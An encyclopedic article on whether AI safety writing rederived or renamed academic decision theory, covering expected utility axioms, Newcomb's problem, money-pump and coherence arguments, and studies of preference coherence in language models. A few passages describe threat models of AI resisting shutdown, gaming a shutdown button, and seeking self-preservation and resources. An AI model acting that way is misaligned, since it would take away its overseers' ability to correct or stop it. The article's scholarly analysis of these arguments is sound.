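# Reinvention of academic decision theory in AI safety writing

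## Two communities that study rational choice

Decision theory is the study of how an agent ought to choose, given its beliefs and desires, when it is unsure what its choice will bring about. Economists, philosophers and statisticians have developed it in journals and books since the 1920s. From about 2000, writers on AI safety took up many of the same questions. Their field is concerned with keeping advanced artificial intelligence from causing harm on a very large scale, and they published mostly on web forums and through small research institutes. Critics, including some AI safety writers, say the group has repeatedly rederived or renamed results already published in the journals. The disputed cases include the argument that any capable agent must maximize expected utility, several treatments of preferences and plans, and a family of decision theories for agents whose choices others can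 predict. People who know both literatures still disagree about how many of these cases are reinventions.

### Journals and forums

Most of the academic theory that bears on these cases was in print by 1990. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) traces it to Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher who proposed in 1926 that we can measure how strongly a person wants things by the gambles she will accept. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved a related theorem in 1944 for gambles with known probabilities. Leonard Savage, a statistician, extended the approach in 1954 to choices where the agent must supply the probabilities from her own beliefs, and the philosopher Richard Jeffrey published a different version in 1965. Between 1976 and 1990, Peter Hammond, Edward McClennen and others examined how the theory applies to sequences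 of choices.

The safety literature is younger and easier to date. In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to Rice's *Timeline of decision theory*, a wiki page, Yudkowsky started the forum LessWrong in February 2009, using his earlier blog posts as its first material. *Rat Traps*, in the magazine Asterisk, describes LessWrong as a gathering place for its members, who call themselves "rationalists" and wrote short treatises on decision theory there. Posts on LessWrong do not need a referee's approval before they appear. Wei Dai posted the proposal now known as updateless decision theory in August 2009, and Yudkowsky followed with a long paper on a related theory in 2010. MIRI opened a forum for more technical work in 2014, and the Alignment Forum, a site for research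 on making AI systems act on the values people intend, launched in beta in July 2018.

AI safety writers turned to rational choice largely because the machines that worried them did not exist. Nobody could run experiments on a superintelligent system in 2005, so anyone who wanted to predict its behaviour needed a description that would hold whatever its design. In *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, Burden and colleagues (2023) write that AI safety writing shifted in the 2000s from speculative futurism to reasoning with decision theory and Bayesian probability. They point out that AI research at large was also moving towards modelling a system as a rational agent that maximizes expected value.

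Several of the field's best-known arguments depend on the assumption that an advanced AI would behave like an expected utility maximizer. Steve Omohundro argued that a system pursuing almost any goal will try to preserve itself and gather resources, because both help it achieve that goal. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, imagined a superintelligent system that turns the Earth into a paperclip factory because someone asked it for paperclips. Nate Soares and colleagues at MIRI studied an agent with a shutdown button and asked how much utility its designers should assign to the button being pressed. If they set the figure too low, the agent resists shutdown. If they set it too high, the agent provokes its overseers into pressing the button. If they set it so that the agent is indifferent, the agent has reason to take large risks and force a shutdown in all but the best outcomes. Burden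 and colleagues observe that humans, the most generally intelligent species known, do not obviously behave like expected utility maximizers.

### Preferences, lotteries and the four axioms

A preference is a comparison between two options. Theorists write A ≼ B when the agent finds B at least as good as A. If A ≼ B holds and B ≼ A does not, the agent strictly prefers B, written A ≺ B. If both hold, the agent is indifferent, written A ~ B. A lottery is a set of outcomes with a probability attached to each, and {pA, (1−p)B} stands for the lottery that yields A with probability p and B otherwise. The outcomes can themselves be lotteries.

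Utility is a number attached to each outcome to record how much the agent wants it. The expected utility of a lottery L, whose outcomes O₁, O₂ and so on have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, is the sum

EU(L) = p₁u(O₁) + p₂u(O₂) + …

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses three holidays to show where utility numbers come from. Suppose someone likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. That ranking doesn't show whether she likes Bangkok nearly as much as Cardiff or barely more than Amsterdam. To find out, we can offer her a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and adjust the odds until she is indifferent. Suppose that happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4. If we set Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok's utility is 3/4, the expected utility of the lottery (1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1). The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary. With Amsterdam at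 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok would be at 4, still three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff.

This procedure assumes that the person values a lottery at its expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern removed that assumption by starting from preferences alone and placing four conditions on them.

| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The agent can compare any two options. | For all A, B: A ≼ B or B ≼ A |
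| Transitivity | If B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A. | If A ≼ B and B ≼ C, then A ≼ C |
| Independence | Mixing the same third option, at the same odds, into both sides of a comparison does not reverse it. | If A ≼ B, then for any C and any p in [0, 1]: {pA, (1−p)C} ≼ {pB, (1−p)C} |
| Continuity | When B lies between A and C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B. | If A ≼ B ≼ C, then for some p in [0, 1]: {pA, (1−p)C} ~ B |

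Their theorem is that an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function whose expected value ranks the lotteries as the agent does. The function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit, as in the holiday example. This is a representation theorem, meaning a proof that anyone whose preferences meet certain axioms can be described as maximizing some quantity. An agent can satisfy the axioms without containing a utility function or doing any multiplication, just as a thrown ball follows a path that an equation describes without solving the equation.

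Every axiom needs a defence, and each has critics. Continuity implies that, however terrible an outcome is, an agent will accept some gamble that carries a tiny chance of it. Many people reject this when the outcome is their own death and the prize is ten dollars, yet they will cross a road to pick up a ten-dollar bill. A common defence of transitivity is the money pump, a series of trades that an agent with intransitive preferences would accept one by one but that leaves it worse off by its own preferences. The French economist Maurice Allais attacked independence in 1953 with a pair of choices in which many sensible people violate it. Many philosophers think rationality does not require completeness. In their view, rationality governs the judgments a person makes but does not oblige her to make one about every pair of options.

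### Judging a plan and judging a step

The four axioms deal with a single choice. For a sequence of choices, theorists draw a decision tree, in which each choice point branches into the available options. Some branches lead to further choice points, often after the agent has learned something, and the tips are final outcomes. Theorists can also write the same problem as a table with one row for each complete plan, but they disagree about when the table and the tree describe the same decision.

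The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example of Ulysses, who must pass the island of the Sirens on his way home to Ithaca. At the first choice point, he can have his crew tie him to the mast and get home somewhat humiliated, or he can sail unrestrained. If he sails unrestrained, he reaches a second choice point, where he can stay on the island for good or continue home with his dignity intact. Before setting out, he ranks the dignified return first, the humiliating return second and staying on the island last.

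Judged in advance, Ulysses's best plan is to sail unrestrained and then continue home, but once he hears the song, his preferences will change and he will stay. A naive chooser ignores that change, sets out on the plan that looks best now and ends up on the island. A sophisticated chooser starts from the last choice point, predicts what he will want there, rules out the branch he will not take and compares what is left. A sophisticated Ulysses therefore has himself tied to the mast. A resolute chooser settles on a plan at the start and carries it out even if his preferences change.

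The encyclopedia entry favors sophisticated choice. It asks what it could mean for someone to act against her own preferences to keep to a plan, and suggests that if she cares about keeping her word, the description of the outcomes should include that. Defenders of resolute choice, including McClennen, mostly have in mind agents who violate independence, rather than people whose tastes a song has changed. An agent who violates independence can judge a plan best at the outset and then prefer a different step along the way.

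### Newcomb's problem

Decision theorists also disagree about what an agent should count as depending on its choice. The physicist William Newcomb devised the standard test case, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A reliable predictor has already guessed what the agent will choose, and put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if it predicted that the agent would take that box alone.

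| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever choice people make, and let a dollar count as one unit of utility. Evidential decision theory values an act by what it would be evidence for, so it uses the probability of each prediction given the act:

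- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Both boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

An evidential decision theorist takes one box, even if the predictor is only slightly better than chance. With these prizes, the two choices have equal evidential value when the predictor is 50.05% accurate, and taking one box has the higher value above that.

Causal decision theory values an act by what it would cause. The agent cannot change a prediction that has already been made, so the probability q that the million is there is the same in both calculations. Taking one box is then worth q × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth q × $1,000,000 + $1,000, which is $1,000 more for every value of q. This agrees with the dominance principle, under which an agent should take an option that is better in every possible state of the world.

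The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* credits Robert Stalnaker with setting out the formal difference between causal and evidential decision theory in a 1972 letter. He replaced the evidential formula's P(S | A), the probability of state S given act A, with the probability of the conditional "if I were to do A, S would obtain". Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed the idea in print in 1978 and treated the two theories separately, and David Lewis and Brian Skyrms soon published versions without such conditionals. Gibbard, Harper and Lewis also noticed that the prisoner's dilemma, an old problem from game theory, has the same structure. Each of two players does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, though both would be better off if both cooperated. If the players are psychological twins, or two copies of one computer program, one player's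 cooperation is strong evidence of the other's without causing it.

One-boxers argue that they end up rich. Causal theorists answer that the problem rewards irrational people, and that an agent standing in front of the boxes would still get $1,000 more by taking both. Some of them judge the plan differently from the step. An agent's character can influence the predictor's guess before it is made, so these theorists can approve of training oneself to be a one-boxer, while holding that it is a mistake to take only one box once the agent faces them. The forum wiki entry *Newcomb's Problem* presents the division between causal and evidential theorists as the most common academic reading as of 2016, alongside the safety writers' own proposal that the agent choose as though it were deciding what its decision algorithm outputs.

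### What would count as reinvention

When a later text contains a result that an earlier one already had, four explanations are open.

- Rediscovery: the later author derived the result without knowing of the earlier work. An earlier publication date is necessary to show this, and so is some sign of ignorance, ideally the author's own admission.
- Renaming: the author knew the result, or took it from people who did, and gave it a new label. Evidence for this would be a statement by the author, or a text that handles the result as familiar while calling it something else.
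- Extension: the author added something, such as a proof where there had been a sketch, or an answer to a case the older theory left open. Only a comparison of the two arguments, line by line if need be, can establish that.
- Ordinary use with citation: the author drew on the earlier work and named it.

One text can belong to more than one of these categories, and academic work also overlaps with earlier academic work. Savage published his theorem in 1954, nearly three decades after Ramsey had proposed different axioms with roughly the same result. Savage had far more influence, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests this may be because Ramsey never gave a full proof. By dates alone Savage would be a rediscoverer, but he supplied the full proof that Ramsey's work lacked.

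A citation is better evidence than a date of whether a post reinvented an idea. In *What wheels do EAs and rationalists reinvent?*, Arepo (2024) invited readers to match ideas from LessWrong and from effective altruism, an overlapping movement concerned with doing the most good, to academic equivalents. One participant nominated a popular post on economic growth as a reinvention of development economics. Another replied that the post mentioned development economics eleven times and cited its literature. That makes the post an ordinary use of the field, even if a critic finds its proposals redundant. A missing citation is much weaker evidence, because forum posts often leave out sources that the writer knows well.

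For that reason, people argue about what an author knew. In *What are some ideas that LessWrong has reinvented*, a discussion from 2023, one commenter accused Yudkowsky of half-reinventing comparative advantage, the textbook explanation of why two parties gain from trade, in a post that never used the term. Another commenter was willing to bet that Yudkowsky had known the concept when he wrote it. A later reply defending him conceded that the post could be called badly written but denied that it was a reinvention. That seems to be the right use of the word, but the first commenter's complaint still holds, because a reader of the post would not learn what to look up.

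### Conservation of expected evidence

A small result in probability shows how these distinctions work in practice. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, starts from the witch trials that the priest Friedrich Spee described in 1631. If the accused was afraid, her fear proved her guilt. If she was not afraid, that proved it too, since witches put on a bold front. Yudkowsky's objection is that both observations cannot count in the same direction. For a hypothesis H and a piece of evidence E that may or may not turn up,

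P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E)

The probability of H before checking for E equals the average of the two probabilities it could have afterwards, weighted by how likely each observation is. So if seeing E would raise the probability of H, failing to see E must lower it.

An engineer thinks there is a 20% chance that a part is faulty. A test flags 90% of faulty parts and 10% of sound ones, so the chance of a flag is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26. If the test flags the part, the probability of a fault rises to 0.18 ÷ 0.26, or about 69%. If it doesn't, the probability falls to 0.02 ÷ 0.74, or about 2.7%. Weighted by the chance of each result, the average is 0.26 × 0.692 + 0.74 × 0.027 ≈ 0.20, the probability she started with. She can expect the test to change her estimate, but not in a particular direction on average, because the possible rise is larger but less likely than the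 possible fall.

Statisticians have a more general theorem, the law of iterated expectations, or law of total expectation. *Law of total expectation* (Soch, 2021) states it as E(X) = E[E(X | Y)], which means that the expected value of a quantity X equals the average of what one would expect X to be after learning Y. Yudkowsky's equation is the special case with a yes-or-no hypothesis and a yes-or-no observation. If X is 1 when the hypothesis is true and 0 when it is false, the expected value of X is the probability of the hypothesis. If Y records whether the evidence E was observed, the law becomes Yudkowsky's equation.

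In the thread that Arepo began, Karthik Tadepalli called it a restatement of the law of iterated expectations, which nobody had acknowledged in the post or its comments. He also complained that Yudkowsky treated it as a consequence of Bayesianism, when it follows from the axioms of probability that everyone accepts. Ben Millwood had argued in the same thread a few days earlier that the theorem had been renamed, not reinvented, and he was sure that nobody at LessWrong had rediscovered it from first principles. He granted that private vocabulary creates a barrier, but did not want anyone to infer that the forum was unfamiliar with mainstream probability theory.

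Yudkowsky's own words favour Millwood. In the post he wrote of a law "which I would name" conservation of expected evidence. A commenter addressed as Barkley searched the web for the phrase, found only that page, and accused him of asserting a law nobody else had heard of. Yudkowsky answered that he was coining the phrase and was "certainly not the first person to point out the law". By 2023 the forum's own wiki page, *Conservation of Expected Evidence* by Nesov, Ruby and colleagues, gave both standard names as alternatives. On this evidence the case is a renaming. Tadepalli is right that the post does not mention the standard name, and Barkley's fruitless search is a fair example of the harm an unfamiliar label can do.

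His second complaint is only half right. The equation does follow from the axioms of probability, as Yudkowsky shows in three lines. But as Barkley objected, it describes one set of probabilities at one moment. It becomes a rule about what a person will believe tomorrow only if we also assume that, on seeing E, she will adopt the probability she now assigns to H given E as her new probability for H. Bayesians call this conditionalization, and Yudkowsky appealed to it in his reply. This premise was not new either, since philosophers had long defended it, and Tadepalli could point to macroeconomics lecture notes that state the law of iterated expectations explicitly about beliefs.

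## Money pumps and the claim that capable agents maximize expected utility

AI safety writers have usually defended expected utility with the coherence argument. They argue that an agent that departs from expected utility will accept bets or trades that leave it worse off by its own standards. A capable agent would not let that happen, so it will behave as an expected utility maximizer. Philosophers and economists had devised these bets and trades decades earlier for a different purpose, which was to show that certain beliefs and preferences are irrational.

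### Bets that lose whatever happens

Frank Ramsey remarked in a 1926 essay that anyone whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability could lose money to a clever bettor however events turned out. The statistician Bruno de Finetti proved in 1937 that the connection holds in both directions. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar 2026) gives a modern statement of his theorem. The probabilities that someone assigns to a finite set of events fit some probability distribution if and only if no combination of bets at those odds guarantees her a loss. Philosophers call a combination that does guarantee a loss a Dutch book.

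Suppose an agent has a credence, or degree of belief, of 0.6 that a coin will land heads and 0.7 that it will land tails. She therefore thinks 60 cents is a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 on heads, and 70 cents for one that pays $1 on tails. A bookmaker sells her both for $1.30. Exactly one ticket pays out, so she receives $1 and loses 30 cents whichever way the coin lands. If her credences were 0.4 and 0.5, she would sell the bookmaker both tickets for 90 cents and have to pay out $1. She avoids a sure loss only if the two credences add up to 1.

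The argument assumes that an agent will both buy and sell bets at a price set by its credence, which few real gamblers would do. It also concerns only beliefs, so an agent with flawless probabilities can still have any preferences.

### Trades that go in a circle

The companion argument for preferences appeared in 1955, when Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes published an example about university posts that they credited to Norman Dalkey. Gustafsson (2022) retells it in *Money-Pump Arguments* with a corrupt dean. A candidate prefers a full professorship at $5,000 (A) to an associate professorship at $5,500 (B), because the higher rank is worth a little less pay. For the same reason, she prefers B to an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). But she prefers C to A, because the extra $1,000 outweighs the difference in rank. She starts with contract A. The dean charges her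 $20 to swap it for C, $20 to swap C for B, and $20 to swap B for A, which leaves her with her original contract and $60 less.

The term "money pump" dates from a 1965 paper by Ward Edwards and colleagues. Gustafsson suspects that the 1955 paper was meant to make a weaker point, that the candidate would regret whichever contract she chose.

Frederic Schick objected in 1986 that a candidate who can see the offers coming need not complete the cycle of trades. Suppose the dean charges a small fee for the last trade only, and let A⁻ be contract A minus that fee. The candidate still prefers A⁻ to B. If she is a sophisticated chooser, she knows she would accept the last trade, from B to A⁻, so accepting the second trade means ending up with A⁻. She prefers C to A⁻, so she will refuse the second trade. The first trade is then just a swap of A for C, which she wants, so she makes that trade and stops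 without paying anything.

The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz replied in 2000 with a pump that works on people who look ahead. The dean now repeats any offer the candidate refuses, up to three offers in all. She would accept the last offer in every case:

| Her first two answers | Contract she then holds | Last offer | Where she ends up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept, accept | B | A⁻ | A⁻ |
| Accept, refuse | C | B | B |
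| Refuse, accept | C | B | B |
| Refuse, refuse | A | C | C |

If she accepts the first offer, her second answer decides between A⁻ and B, so she accepts again and gets A⁻. If she refuses the first offer, her second answer decides between B and C, so she accepts and gets B. Her first answer therefore decides between A⁻ and B, so she accepts and ends up paying for a contract she could have kept for free.

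This reasoning requires her to predict that she would choose sensibly even after a move that no sensible person would make. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz removed that assumption in 2020 by putting the payment first. The dean begins by asking for a small fee in return for making no more offers. If she refuses, he offers B, and if she refuses that, he offers C. At the last step she would take C over A, so at the second she would take B over C. Refusing to pay would therefore leave her with B. She prefers A⁻ to B, so she pays at once, which leaves no later step for her to predict wrongly.

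Even this version assumes that only the options still ahead of her should guide a choice, which a resolute chooser denies. It also rules out only cyclic preferences, whereas expected utility theory requires all four of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Gustafsson argues for each axiom, but his pump for transitivity assumes completeness, his pump for independence assumes both of those, and his argument for continuity assumes the other three and is, by his own account, only almost a money pump. All three arguments therefore depend on his pump for completeness, which an agent can escape by never taking an option worse than one it has already turned down.

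### From irrational to unlikely

Steve Omohundro used this material to predict how machines would behave. In a 2007 talk on his website, Self-Aware Systems, he said that an AI that improved itself would become a rational economic agent, whether it began as a neural network, an evolutionary algorithm or a theorem prover. It would do so by removing its irrationalities and "vulnerabilities", the places where it might suffer loss or death. In *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence*, Omohundro (2007) argued that such an agent would therefore have drives towards efficiency, self-preservation, acquiring resources and creativity.

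The paper's appendix offers a derivation of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem "from a lack of vulnerabilities rather than from given axioms". Omohundro names the theorem and describes part of his argument as a simpler variant of one that the economist Jerry Green published in 1987. He was therefore not rediscovering expected utility, and he claimed only the derivation as new. A critique on LessWrong, *AI prediction case study 5*, identifies the step from the theorem to real machines as a key assumption of his argument.

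Most AI safety readers know the version in Yudkowsky's (2017) essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*. He imagines preferring onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. About to receive a mushroom slice, he pays a penny to change it for pineapple, then accepts a free change to onion and another back to mushroom. He ends up with the original slice and one penny less. The example has the same structure as the 1955 one, with toppings in place of contracts. Yudkowsky calls this a dominated strategy, since he could have kept both the slice and the penny.

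The essay then extends the pattern to quantities. Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades 8 apples for 2 oranges, then 1 orange for 2 apples, then 1 orange for 3 apples, and ends with 5 apples and 1 orange. She valued an orange at four apples when she bought and at two or three when she sold. If she had traded at consistent relative values, she could not have lost fruit this way. Yudkowsky introduces utility as a common unit for such values.

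Probability comes in the same way. An agent who gives heads 60% and tails 70% will accept a gamble that costs 1 apple and returns 0.8 apples on either side of the coin, because 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04. She has swapped an apple for four fifths of one. Yudkowsky notes that this is essentially a Dutch book, and he builds a further one for conditional probability. Let three tickets each pay $1:

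- The first pays if Q happens, and costs 60 cents.
- The second pays if R happens, costs 70 cents, and is void with a refund if Q does not happen.
- The third pays if both happen, and costs 20 cents.

The first two prices imply that the third should be 0.6 × 0.7, or 42 cents. Someone who sells the agent ten each of the first two and buys ten of the third gains $4 if Q doesn't happen and $1 if it does, whether or not R happens. The essay ends its argument with Allais's gambles, where an agent pays a penny to flip a switch and another to flip it back, much as the agent in the pizza example pays to trade pizzas and ends up with the one it started with.

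Yudkowsky mentions Omohundro, for an example about taxi rides between three Californian cities, and the theorems of Abraham Wald and Richard Cox. He does not mention Ramsey, de Finetti or the source of the 1955 example. But he presents expected utility as a formalism found "in all the textbooks" and uses the standard term "Dutch book", so he is plainly not claiming these arguments as his own. His account is a popular exposition with few citations, and it does not show readers where to find the objections about foresight.

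The essay goes beyond a textbook in two ways. First, Yudkowsky concedes that perfect coherence takes too much computation to achieve, but says that if a powerful machine's mistakes are too subtle for people to spot, they may have to model it as coherent anyway. Second, he makes a much stronger claim about the mathematics. He writes that a large family of "coherence theorems" all lead to expected utility, and that failing to look like an expected utility agent "does always correspond to employing dominated strategies". He is more cautious in a footnote, where he calls his demonstrations "intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist". For the real argument he refers readers to Wald's complete class theorem, which he admits he cannot reduce to a simple demonstration.

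### What the theorems prove

In February 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley published a forum post titled "There are no coherence theorems." Thornley set out the coherence argument in two premises. The first is that certain theorems show that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless we can represent it as maximizing expected utility. The second is that sufficiently advanced artificial agents will not pursue dominated strategies. Earlier critics had mostly questioned the second premise or the inferences people drew from the conclusion. Thornley examined the theorems and argued that the first premise is false.

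| Theorem | What it assumes | What follows | Does it concern sure losses or dominated strategies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern | Preferences over lotteries that satisfy the four axioms | The agent ranks lotteries by expected utility | No |
| Savage | Axioms on preferences among acts, completeness included | The same, with probabilities drawn from the preferences | No |
| Bolker–Jeffrey | Axioms on preferences among propositions, completeness included | The same, in Jeffrey's version of the theory | No |
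| Dutch book | An agent who bets at odds set by her credences | She avoids sure loss only if her credences obey the probability axioms and she updates by conditionalization | Yes, but it constrains only beliefs |
| Cox | Axioms on degrees of belief | Degrees of belief behave like probabilities | No |
| Complete class | Complete and transitive preferences over what each act brings about in each state of the world | A policy escapes domination if and only if it maximizes expected utility for some set of probabilities, all above zero | Yes, but it assumes completeness |

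Of these, the complete class theorem comes closest to the premise. Suppose a doctor needs a rule for turning test results into treatments. A rule is dominated if another does at least as well whether or not the patient is ill, and better in one of those cases. The theorem implies that the undominated rules are the ones that are best for some prior probability of illness. But the proof assumes a number for how bad each result is, such as treating a healthy patient or missing a sick one. The doctor can supply those numbers only if she can already rank all the results against one another.

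Money-pump arguments are meant to justify the axioms of expected utility theory, but Thornley does not count their conclusions as theorems because they depend on contestable assumptions about how agents choose over time.

Thornley traced the false premise to Omohundro's appendix and found two errors there. The first is that Omohundro overlooked completeness, which led him to treat preferences without cycles as transitive and to suppose that any transitive relation ranks everything. Preferences without cycles can violate transitivity even when an agent can compare every pair. Suppose she strictly prefers A to B, and is indifferent between B and C and between C and A. Her strict preferences form no cycle, so she has no reason to make two of the three swaps in the pizza example. Yet she violates transitivity, because to her B is as good as C and C is as good as A, but B is not as good as A.

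The second error is that Omohundro overlooked the continuity axiom. His treatment of gambles relies on Green, who assumed every von Neumann–Morgenstern axiom except independence and claimed only "a qualified bolstering" of the case for independence. Green's paper stated these limits, but Omohundro's simplified version omitted them.

### Shah's reply

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, answered in the comments that the headline was simply wrong. Every theorem has assumptions, Shah wrote, and it is easy to prove one that moves from "no money pumps" to a real conclusion about an agent. Let A(x, y) be the amount the agent would pay to move from world x to world y, with a negative number meaning that someone would have to pay it. Suppose no sequence of moves that returns to its starting point has a positive total price. Then

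if A(x, y) > 0 and A(y, z) > 0, then A(z, x) < 0.

The proof is that if A(z, x) were zero or more, the three payments around the circle would add up to more than zero, which is a money pump. For example, an agent who would pay $3 to go from x to y and $2 to go from y to z must demand at least $5 to go back from z to x.

Thornley agreed that this was a theorem but pointed out that it establishes only the absence of cycles, not that the agent maximizes expected utility. Shah had also noted that the notation assumes completeness, because A assigns a price to every pair of worlds.

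Shah's second complaint was that turning mathematics into English always drops some conditions, so it is unreasonable to accuse a writer of error because a one-sentence summary left one out. Shah would have supported a request that researchers highlight completeness, but thought Thornley's definition of a coherence theorem "pretty weird". Thornley replied that writers who had the complete class theorem in mind could have added the words "with complete and transitive preferences", and would probably not have listed Cox and Savage alongside it.

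By the end the two agreed on nearly all the substance. Shah accepted that no coherence theorems exist in Thornley's sense, and Thornley accepted that the premise becomes true if it is restricted to agents with complete and transitive preferences. Both thought that an argument for AI risk can't rest on these theorems alone and must also explain why an AI would have goals in the first place. They still disagreed, as Shah put it, about whether people had been making a major error.

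The record suggests that they had. Yudkowsky's "always" is hard to read as shorthand for a theorem about agents with complete preferences. When John Wentworth nominated the essay for LessWrong's annual review, he granted that it had major problems, but wrote that most objectors knew only the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, whose assumptions they rightly found too strong, and had not heard of Savage's theorem or the complete class theorem. Both of those also assume completeness. Even Shah's sceptical 2018 post opened with the unqualified statement that anyone who departs from expected utility theory must be following a dominated strategy. The habit has continued in a milder form since the correction. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, presents the von Neumann–Morgenstern result as "the classical coherence theorem", though it lists the axioms as conditions.

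### Doubts before and after

Shah's 2018 post had objected that even if an agent does maximize expected utility, that tells us very little, because some utility function fits any behaviour. A machine that sits still forever, for example, maximizes a utility function that assigns 1 to the history in which it sits still and 0 to every other. Shah also held that no coherence argument shows that an agent must have preferences at all. Thornley's point about completeness is similar, because an agent with no preferences is the extreme case of an agent that leaves pairs of options unranked. Shah therefore denied that Thornley's criticism was new, although nobody before Thornley seems to have said that the cited theorems fail to support the premise.

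Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts took a middle position in 2021. She agreed that the arguments do not show that advanced AI must satisfy the axioms. But she expected some pressure toward coherence, because a system that already has some goals has a reason to become more coherent if incoherence makes it lose things it values. This claim is weaker than Omohundro's, and Thornley's check does not refute it, but it remains open whether the pressure would be enough to make a system's preferences complete.

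Philosophers began discussing the argument in journals in the same year as Thornley's post. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales, a professional philosopher, credits Omohundro and Yudkowsky with inspiring the version he examines, although its parts came from his own field. He argues that behaving as an expected utility maximizer can have considerable drawbacks for an agent and only limited benefits. An agent that will rarely meet a determined exploiter may do better to accept occasional losses.

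Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, use these criticisms in a wider attack on what they call the preferentist approach. By this they mean the assumption that preferences capture human values, that rationality consists in satisfying them, and that alignment consists in matching an AI to them. They raise three objections to expected utility as a standard for advanced AI:

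- It is not rationally required. They cite Thornley, and work by Petersen that turns Thornley's escape from money pumps into a formal rule of choice. Thornley took no position on what rationality demands of people, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues do. They think the escape puts pressure on Gustafsson's assumption that only the options ahead should count.
- It is often impossible to compute. They cite a 2022 result by Camara that, for a large class of utility functions, no agent can work out choices that satisfy the axioms in a practical amount of time. It must then approximate, or satisfy the axioms while giving up on its original goals.
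- It is uninformative, for the reason Shah gave.

If AI systems need not be expected utility maximizers, designers have more choices. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour tools that are coherent within one task and have no preferences about the rest of the world. To achieve this, they suggest leaving preferences between tasks incomplete. Changing a system's reward with each task would not be enough, because a system that adds up its rewards across all its tasks still has one overall utility function, and has a reason to steer its user towards the instructions that yield the most reward.

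These criticisms weaken the coherence argument as a proof about all capable agents, but they do not show that the agents people build will be incoherent. Since 2025, researchers have been able to examine directly whether those agents are coherent.

### Measuring coherence in language models

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 language models pairs drawn from 500 short descriptions of events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. The model had to answer only "A" or "B". The researchers asked each question repeatedly and in both orders, and then fitted a utility model in which each outcome has an average utility μ and a spread σ. The chance that a model prefers x to y is

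P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the difference in averages equals the combined spread, for example, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

The share of sampled triples that formed a preference cycle fell steeply as models grew, to below 1% in the largest models. The fitted utilities also predicted choices better in larger models. Mazeika and colleagues then had models compare lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. Expected utility theory requires the utility of a lottery to equal the average utility of its outcomes, and larger models came closer to meeting this requirement. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models chose their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

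In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models carry out the tasks they picked, because merely choosing between descriptions has no consequences for a model. The tasks included answering one of two questions and starting one of two pieces of professional work. More capable models again had stronger preferences and fewer cycles. Other papers report the same basic pattern. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports transitivity scores between 0.957 and 1. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), a single utility ranking predicted 94% of held-out choices across seven models, but the preferences did not work when the researchers tried to use them as incentives.

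Harder tests have given worse results. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, suspected that fitting a utility function to a fixed list of choices is too easy a test of coherence. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 of the original outcomes, from least to most attractive, and compared every version with the same 30 alternatives. A coherent model should choose an outcome at least as often as it improves. Without step-by-step reasoning, the standard version of GPT-5.4 met that condition in 41% of cases. With reasoning, it reached 59%, while the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini reached 74%. The test is strict, since one small dip across the seven versions counts as a failure. But such noise does not obviously explain why the smaller model did better, and the result is evidence against a simple link between coherence and size.

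Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked whether the remaining inconsistencies are random errors around a single ranking. GPT-OSS 20B was told that a runaway car must hit one of two people. It chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. Across seven open-weight models, such patterns were too regular to be explained by any single ranking with independent noise. In many cases, a mixture of several internally consistent rankings predicted the choices better. Chawla and colleagues compare this to voting, where a majority can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A even though each voter's ranking is consistent.

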